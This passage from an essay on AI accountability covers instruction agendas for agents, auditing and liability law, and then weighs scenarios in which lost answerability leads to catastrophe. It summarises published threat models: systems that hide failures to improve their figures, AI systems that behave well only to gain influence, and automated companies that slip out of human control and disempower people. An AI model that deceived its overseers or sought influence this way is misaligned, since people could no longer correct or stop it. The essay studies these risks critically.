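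They propose that the person in charge make most of her judgments in advance. She gives the agent what they call a normative agenda, which contains rules, values, limits and a list of situations in which it must stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects the records and improves the agenda. The head of the research group might tell her agent never to send unpublished work outside the group, and to refer every message from a journalist to her.

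Baum and colleagues want an AI agent to respond to a person's broader purposes as well as her immediate instructions. A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way perfectly without taking into account that its owner would rather arrive safely than quickly. Human assistants learn such preferences by working with people, but an AI agent may not, so somebody has to write them down.

This would make it easier to answer for what an agent did. If it forwarded a manuscript to the wrong person, investigators could ask whether the head of the group forgot to forbid this, whether the system translated her rule badly, whether the agent disobeyed, or whether she had failed to notice earlier mistakes. She could give her own reasons for whatever she had written. If the agent disobeyed a clear rule, though, she could only say what she had told it to do. Part of the record she would inspect is the agent's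 own account of its choices, which brings back the problem Chen and colleagues found. The proposal is also philosophical, and Baum and colleagues do not test whether people can write good agendas.

### Auditors and whom they answer to

An agency can answer to the public directly, by publishing how its system works, or indirectly, by opening it to auditors who examine it on the public's behalf. Loi and Spielkamp defend both routes. Unlike most claimants, auditors can look at confidential files and have the time and training to understand them. But Loi and Spielkamp also examined 16 sets of guidelines on AI in government, and although some described something like auditing, it was often unclear what auditors were entitled to see and what an audit was meant to achieve.

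The EU's July 2026 regulation is much clearer about this for the systems that the European Commission's AI Office supervises. The office's inspectors may enter a company's premises, copy records, ask staff to explain documents and record their replies. The office can also order the company to keep its data and, if it gives incomplete answers, impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. The OpenClaw operator reportedly deleted the agent's machines, and the benefit agency might not keep its old model, so a duty to preserve records could matter as much as the power to ask questions.

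The United States has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies and President Trump signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Earlier that month Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

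Evaluators who work inside a company could learn a good deal that an annual audit would miss, because they could question engineers who still remember what happened. METR's brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what outsiders with access can find out. But a company that invites evaluators can usually decide what they may publish. Evaluators who report only to the company help it understand its own systems but don't make it answer to anyone else.

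Loi and Spielkamp notice a similar problem inside public agencies. An applicant whom the recruiter turned down may be entitled to an explanation from the human resources department, but not from the manager who told the recruiter to use the software or from the firm that made it. An auditor could question all of them, but unless the applicant has a right to the auditor's findings, she will receive only a certificate that the system passed, without the reasons.

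### Whether good results are enough

Someone might reply that the certificate is what matters. Most people would rather have a system that rarely makes mistakes than one that makes many and explains them well. Alex John London's argument about medicine supports this. An auditor who compares a thousand stops with the full case files will probably prevent more wrongful stops than a thousand well-written letters would.

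This is a good argument for testing, but testing depends on explanations more than it seems to. To measure the software's error rate, someone has to find out which stops were mistakes, and claimants who contest them are a main source of that information. If the agency counts every unappealed stop as correct, the software will appear more accurate as the agency's letters get vaguer, because fewer people will know what to dispute. A careful auditor would check a random sample of cases instead, but she might find only the employer's figure on file, while the claimant knew about the back pay.

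Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company that supplies a government with software for important decisions about citizens. The company's chief executive is wiser than anyone in the government, and she has the software follow her own principles, which are fairer than the ones the government asked for. The officials don't understand the software well enough to notice. The citizens are better off, but they did not choose her principles, do not know about them and can't vote her out. Anyone who thinks a government owes its citizens an account of how it governs them will think something has gone wrong, even though every test would show an improvement.

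The objection is weaker for private services that people can leave. A customer who dislikes a film recommendation hardly needs anyone to justify it. The objection is stronger for the benefit agency, which exercises public power over people who have nowhere else to go.

### Suing for the reasons

Lawsuits usually end in a payment rather than an explanation. Air Canada had to pay its passenger without explaining its chatbot, and California's AB 316 prevents a company from blaming its AI but doesn't require it to say what went wrong. But a court that can order a company to hand over its records may obtain reasons from it during the case.

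The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it to someone who plausibly claimed it had harmed them. If the provider or user refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some cases the court could also have presumed that the defendant's fault led to what the system did, so the victim would not have had to trace the cause through an opaque model.

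That presumption would have helped victims get compensation by letting them win without an explanation. The disclosure order would have been more useful to someone who wanted one. Companies would also have had something to lose by keeping no records, an incentive the benefit agency lacks. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Part of the idea survives in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and will let courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence, but it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A woman who has lost only her rent money could not use it, and would have to rely on her GDPR rights and whatever appeal her country allows.

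## Whether lost answerability could lead to catastrophe

The failures described so far harmed particular people, such as subpostmasters and welfare claimants. Some writers on AI fear that failures like these could add up to a catastrophe for everyone. The path they have in mind goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can say why an important system acts as it does.
2. People therefore discover its faults late, after the harm has become obvious.
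3. By then other organisations rely on the system's results, so correcting it has become expensive.
4. The organisation puts off the correction and gives the system more work, while the staff who used to do that work leave.
5. Uncorrected faults accumulate across many systems, until a shock makes so many of them fail together that nobody can repair the damage.

This process could go far at the benefit agency. Suppose banks and letting agents start buying data on whose payments the agency has stopped. Five years later, an auditor finds that the address rule was a mistake. Removing the rule from the software is now easier than correcting its effects, because the mistake has spread into credit scores and tenancy records, and the agency has closed the offices where caseworkers used to decide claims by hand.

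That would be a scandal but not a catastrophe. A catastrophe would require much the same to happen in electricity, food supply, banking and the armed forces at about the same time, and badly enough to prevent recovery. No step makes the next inevitable, either. For example, an agency that can't explain its software may still test it often enough to find most faults early.

### How faults accumulate

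Late discovery lets faults build up, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 new faults enter a system every month, and staff find and fix a constant share, s, of all the faults then in it. If there are F faults at the start of a month, there will be F + 20 − sF a month later. The number settles at 20/s, where monthly repairs (sF) equal the 20 new faults.

| Share of faults fixed each month | Faults in the system once the number settles | Average time a fault lasts | Repairs each month |
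| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 per cent | 100 | 5 months | 20 |
| 5 per cent | 400 | 20 months | 20 |

Staff end up making 20 repairs a month in both cases, so the director could not tell from a monthly count of repairs whether her system contained 100 faults or 400. The count would be even more misleading during the change from one to the other. Suppose the engineers who understood the system leave, and the share of faults fixed each month drops from 20 per cent to 5. In the first month the remaining staff fix only 5 faults. The director may conclude that the software is getting better, but a year later it contains about 238 faults.

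But the number still settles. On these assumptions, losing most of their understanding leaves people with a system four times as faulty, and it gets no worse after that. A catastrophe requires at least one of the assumptions to fail:

- *New faults arrive at a steady rate.* If the organisation keeps adding software, more faults arrive each month and the total keeps rising.
- *Staff fix the same share however many faults there are.* If they can manage only 15 repairs a month, the total grows by 5 a month for ever. On the other hand, a flood of faults may bring complaints, journalists and a bigger repair budget, so that the share goes up.
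- *Faults do not cause other faults.* Suppose every 100 unfixed faults cause 4 new ones a month, for example by feeding bad data to other systems. The total then settles at 20/(s − 0.04), which is 125 if staff fix 20 per cent and 2,000 if they fix 5 per cent. If every 100 faults cause 6 new ones, staff who fix 5 per cent never catch up.
- *Faults do harm separately, and all do about as much.* Some disasters happen only when two faults coincide, and 400 faults can form about sixteen times as many pairs as 100. A single fault in the controls of a power grid may also matter more than all the rest.

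Much of the disagreement about catastrophe therefore concerns whether faults multiply faster than people correct them. The published scenarios give different reasons to think they might.

### When the figures look good

The calculation depends on staff recognising a fault when they see one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, gave a reason to doubt that this will last in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he argues that trial and error is good at achieving goals people can measure quickly and bad at achieving others. A campaign can test many messages to find out which gets Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't find out that way whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano expects machine learning to make trial and error much more powerful, and so to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they care about.

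One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. Eventually it does this by hiding its failures and intimidating people who might complain, which improves the figures as well as preventing crime would. For a while people notice such things, choose better measures and ban the worst methods. But as the systems become more complicated, correcting them also becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people leave it to more trial and error aimed at more measures. Christiano thinks most people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer for a time.

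Lost answerability contributes to this scenario. If a police chief truthfully explains why complaints fell, the person asking learns whether crime fell or people became more afraid to complain. If nobody knows why the methods work, people can judge them only by the figures. The benefit agency's director would have the same problem if she judged her agency's unchecked letters by the number of complaints.

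Christiano offers an argument rather than data. Organisations manipulated their figures long before AI, and auditors and journalists often caught them. His scenario requires manipulation to improve faster than checking for so long that people can no longer catch up.

### When stopping costs too much

People may also discover a problem too late to fix it, because they already depend on the system that causes it. Andrew Critch describes a hypothetical case in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't fall behind. Mostly automated companies in construction, utilities and raw materials begin to trade with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They use their own digital currencies, so auditors learn little. Because their goods are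 cheap and plentiful, it is hard to persuade a court that they have harmed anybody, and even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

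Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. He thinks competition to produce more is robust in the same way, so repairing or closing one company may change very little.

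Explanations alone would not save the people in this story. In the version with automated banks, governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are spending and why. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer, so the stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. In the end, people know what is happening but could stop it only by fighting the companies and everyone who relies on them.

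The least convincing part is the companies' change from supplying people to ignoring them. Companies have owners, and it is not obvious why a company that pursued its owners' interests would destroy the air they breathe. Critch's explanation is that the companies' objectives are huge, opaque sets of numbers, which training adjusted to produce good business results early on, so nobody knows what the companies will do when they no longer need human customers. Lost answerability matters most here, because owners who could find out what their company was pursuing might object while they could still act.

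Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a more general reason why people might lose the power to object. They think economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does most of this work, governments will have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. They point out that states living on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

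Kulveit and colleagues say that people can question a human official, but automated decisions may be too complex for anyone to review meaningfully, and a reviewer may need yet more AI to do it. They also think that trouble in one part of society spreads to others, because companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Some remedies could make things worse. For example, if the state supports everyone whose job has disappeared, people come to depend on the state just when it no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence permanently, and perhaps die out, without any AI system trying to seize power. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

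On this account, though, understanding matters less than bargaining power. A government that could explain every decision perfectly might still ignore citizens it needed nothing from, as the ruler with the passport system did. The account also relies heavily on AI replacing people in nearly every role. A government that automates benefits but still needs nurses, soldiers and taxpayers has good reason to listen to them.

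### When many failures meet

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the "decisive" route, a single event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent machine taking over the world's resources to make paperclips. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

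She illustrates this second possibility with a story set in 2040. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust the news or their governments fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

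The story adds interactions between problems to the calculation. Each problem is bad but survivable, and together they prevent people from dealing with any of them. Lost answerability is only a contributing factor, since a deliberate attack triggers the collapse. It would matter more during the recovery, because engineers who don't know why automated systems are failing can't easily decide which ones to switch back on first.

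Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but most of those economies recovered, so it does little to show that the world can't recover.

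The second half of Christiano's essay also describes a sudden collapse. Training might produce systems that behave well only because good behaviour wins them more influence. During a war or a natural disaster, some of them might fail and cause others to fail, until people could no longer cope. He thinks this would differ from an ordinary accident because people would be left with powerful systems they couldn't get rid of. He says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. They are a separate danger from lost answerability, but a society that can't tell why its systems behave well is less likely to notice them.

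### Correction without understanding

People have long corrected things they do not understand. A voter who can't follow economic policy can still see that prices have doubled and help vote the government out. Customers who don't know how a bank's computers work still leave if it keeps losing their money, and regulators can withdraw a drug that harms patients before anyone knows why it does. In the calculation, elections, markets and tests all raise the share of faults that people fix, whether or not anyone can explain them.

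These methods do least for people like the claimant. There are too few like her to swing an election, and she can't switch to another benefit agency. But this is also a reason to doubt that lost answerability would lead to catastrophe, because a harm that threatens everyone is much harder to overlook than one that falls on a few thousand people with little influence. Robodebt and Horizon did terrible damage and lasted for years, but neither brought down other institutions, and courts and public inquiries eventually exposed both.

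A defender of the scenarios can reply that people may be comfortable while the dangerous changes happen. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which the economy grows quickly and people remain well off but lose control of decisions about the future. Voters would not see an obvious warning, such as prices doubling. The good record of past corrections also comes from a time when people still did most of the work, so they could strike, refuse orders or go back to paper records.

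In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do. He objects that the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door, which people may then decide not to go through.

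Jedlička's complaint is partly right. Robodebt ended because claimants, lawyers and legislators fought it, and a forecast that assumed they would accept it would have been wrong. But he overstates how much the scenarios leave out. Kasirzadeh's diagram shows partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why resistance might fail. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, and thinks that some countries will "really put on the brakes" but then fall behind. The disagreement is about whether the opposition would win. Jedlička does not claim to know, and his list of social forces includes lock-in, which makes a bad course hard to leave. He also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause major upheavals before the technology arrives, so not all the futures he adds are safer.

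### The flash crash as a test

The flash crash of 2010 is a rough test of whether people can stop a failure they don't understand. On the afternoon of 6 May, American share prices, which had been falling all day, suddenly plunged. Shares in some large companies briefly traded for one cent. At about a quarter to three, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. When trading in the contract resumed, its price steadied and then rose, and most shares had recovered within about twenty minutes. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

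Nobody knew at the time what had happened. Nearly five months later, two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint explanation. An investment fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, at a pace that depended on trading volume but not on price. Fast automated traders passed the contracts back and forth, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. The Chicago exchange publicly disputed that the fund's orders had caused the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, and alleged that his fake orders had contributed to it. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, but many economists doubted that he had much effect on the crash.

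The pause worked in five seconds, though people were still arguing about the cause of the crash years later. This is good evidence that it is possible to stop a failure that nobody can explain. The pause's designers only had to decide in advance that certain price movements were a reason to stop, and did not have to foresee this particular crash.

They also had several advantages. Problems show up in prices within seconds, and a market, unlike a hospital or a power grid, can close for five seconds without hurting anyone. Investors could judge roughly what the companies were worth without relying on the trading programs, so they were willing to buy when trading resumed. The exchanges had records that let them cancel the worst trades. No figure plunges when the benefit agency wrongly stops a payment, and none would in the comfortable decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The crash is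 therefore much better evidence about sudden, visible failures than about slow ones.

Even in this case, fixing the problem without fully understanding it caused new problems. Regulators responded to the crash by introducing automatic trading halts for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, another day of sharp falls, nearly 1,300 of these halts made it harder to work out what some investment funds were worth, because the shares those funds held were not trading. Markets recovered from that disruption too.

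### Machines that check machines

AI may also be better than people at finding faults. If AI tools raised the share of faults an organisation fixes each month from 5 to 40 per cent, the number of unfixed faults would settle at 50 instead of 400. Even if the organisation also used AI to write more software and new faults doubled to 40 a month, the number would settle at 100, the same number the careful staff began with. This is plausible, since He and colleagues saw no sudden drop in quality when a software firm moved much of its code review to machines.

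The danger is that the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when similar AI agents all make the same mistake, their failure can look exactly like agreement, because every agent is confident and none reports a problem. Suppose the checker can't detect 2 of the original 20 new faults a month. It keeps the rest under control and its reports look excellent, but after ten years the system contains 240 faults that the checker can't detect.

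An organisation can reduce this risk by using checkers that different people built in different ways, and by having someone examine a random sample of cases from scratch. How well this works depends on how much the blind spots overlap, and researchers can measure that overlap. If somebody also checks the checkers, then using AI to check AI therefore weakens the argument for catastrophe considerably.

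### Failures that people can't undo

The amount of damage does not determine whether a failure is permanent. A blackout that kills thousands of people may leave a country able to rebuild its grid and govern itself, while a rich and peaceful society might have given up control of its future for good. To recover from a failure, people have to notice it while they can still act, and they need enough power to get the system stopped. Stopping it also has to do less harm than letting it run, and people need another way to do its work in the meantime.

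In 2010, traders and exchanges had all of these. The subpostmasters lacked some of them for years but could still turn to courts, journalists and members of parliament. In Critch's story the people notice, but by then they have no other source of food or power and cannot force the companies to stop. Christiano described the same situation in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He compared delegating work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. After a while there is no one else to do the work, and the new workforce could stop anyone from reversing the decision.

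Losing answerability mainly affects whether people notice faults in time. It does not by itself destroy the alternatives to automated systems or take away anyone's power to insist on change, so a society could lose much answerability and still recover. The loss becomes more dangerous when organisations also dismiss the people who could take over, because there may be nobody left to do the work when someone discovers a fault. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)*, which maps a scenario where AI displaces human workers, accordingly places much of the remedy downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs.

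It may be hard to tell when a society is approaching the point of no return. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to look for early warning signs, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, for example, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. Christiano warns that if people are good at correcting small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one that shows them how dependent they have become.

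An organisation can find this out before a failure. The benefit agency could switch off its software for one week a year and have caseworkers decide the claims. Some payments would be late, and the agency would have to keep more staff than it otherwise needs. Such an exercise would be far more expensive for an electricity company or an army, and Christiano expects that it would also be expensive to reduce a whole society's dependence on fragile machines. But if the caseworkers could not get the payments out, the director would learn this in a week she had chosen, and she could switch the software back on.
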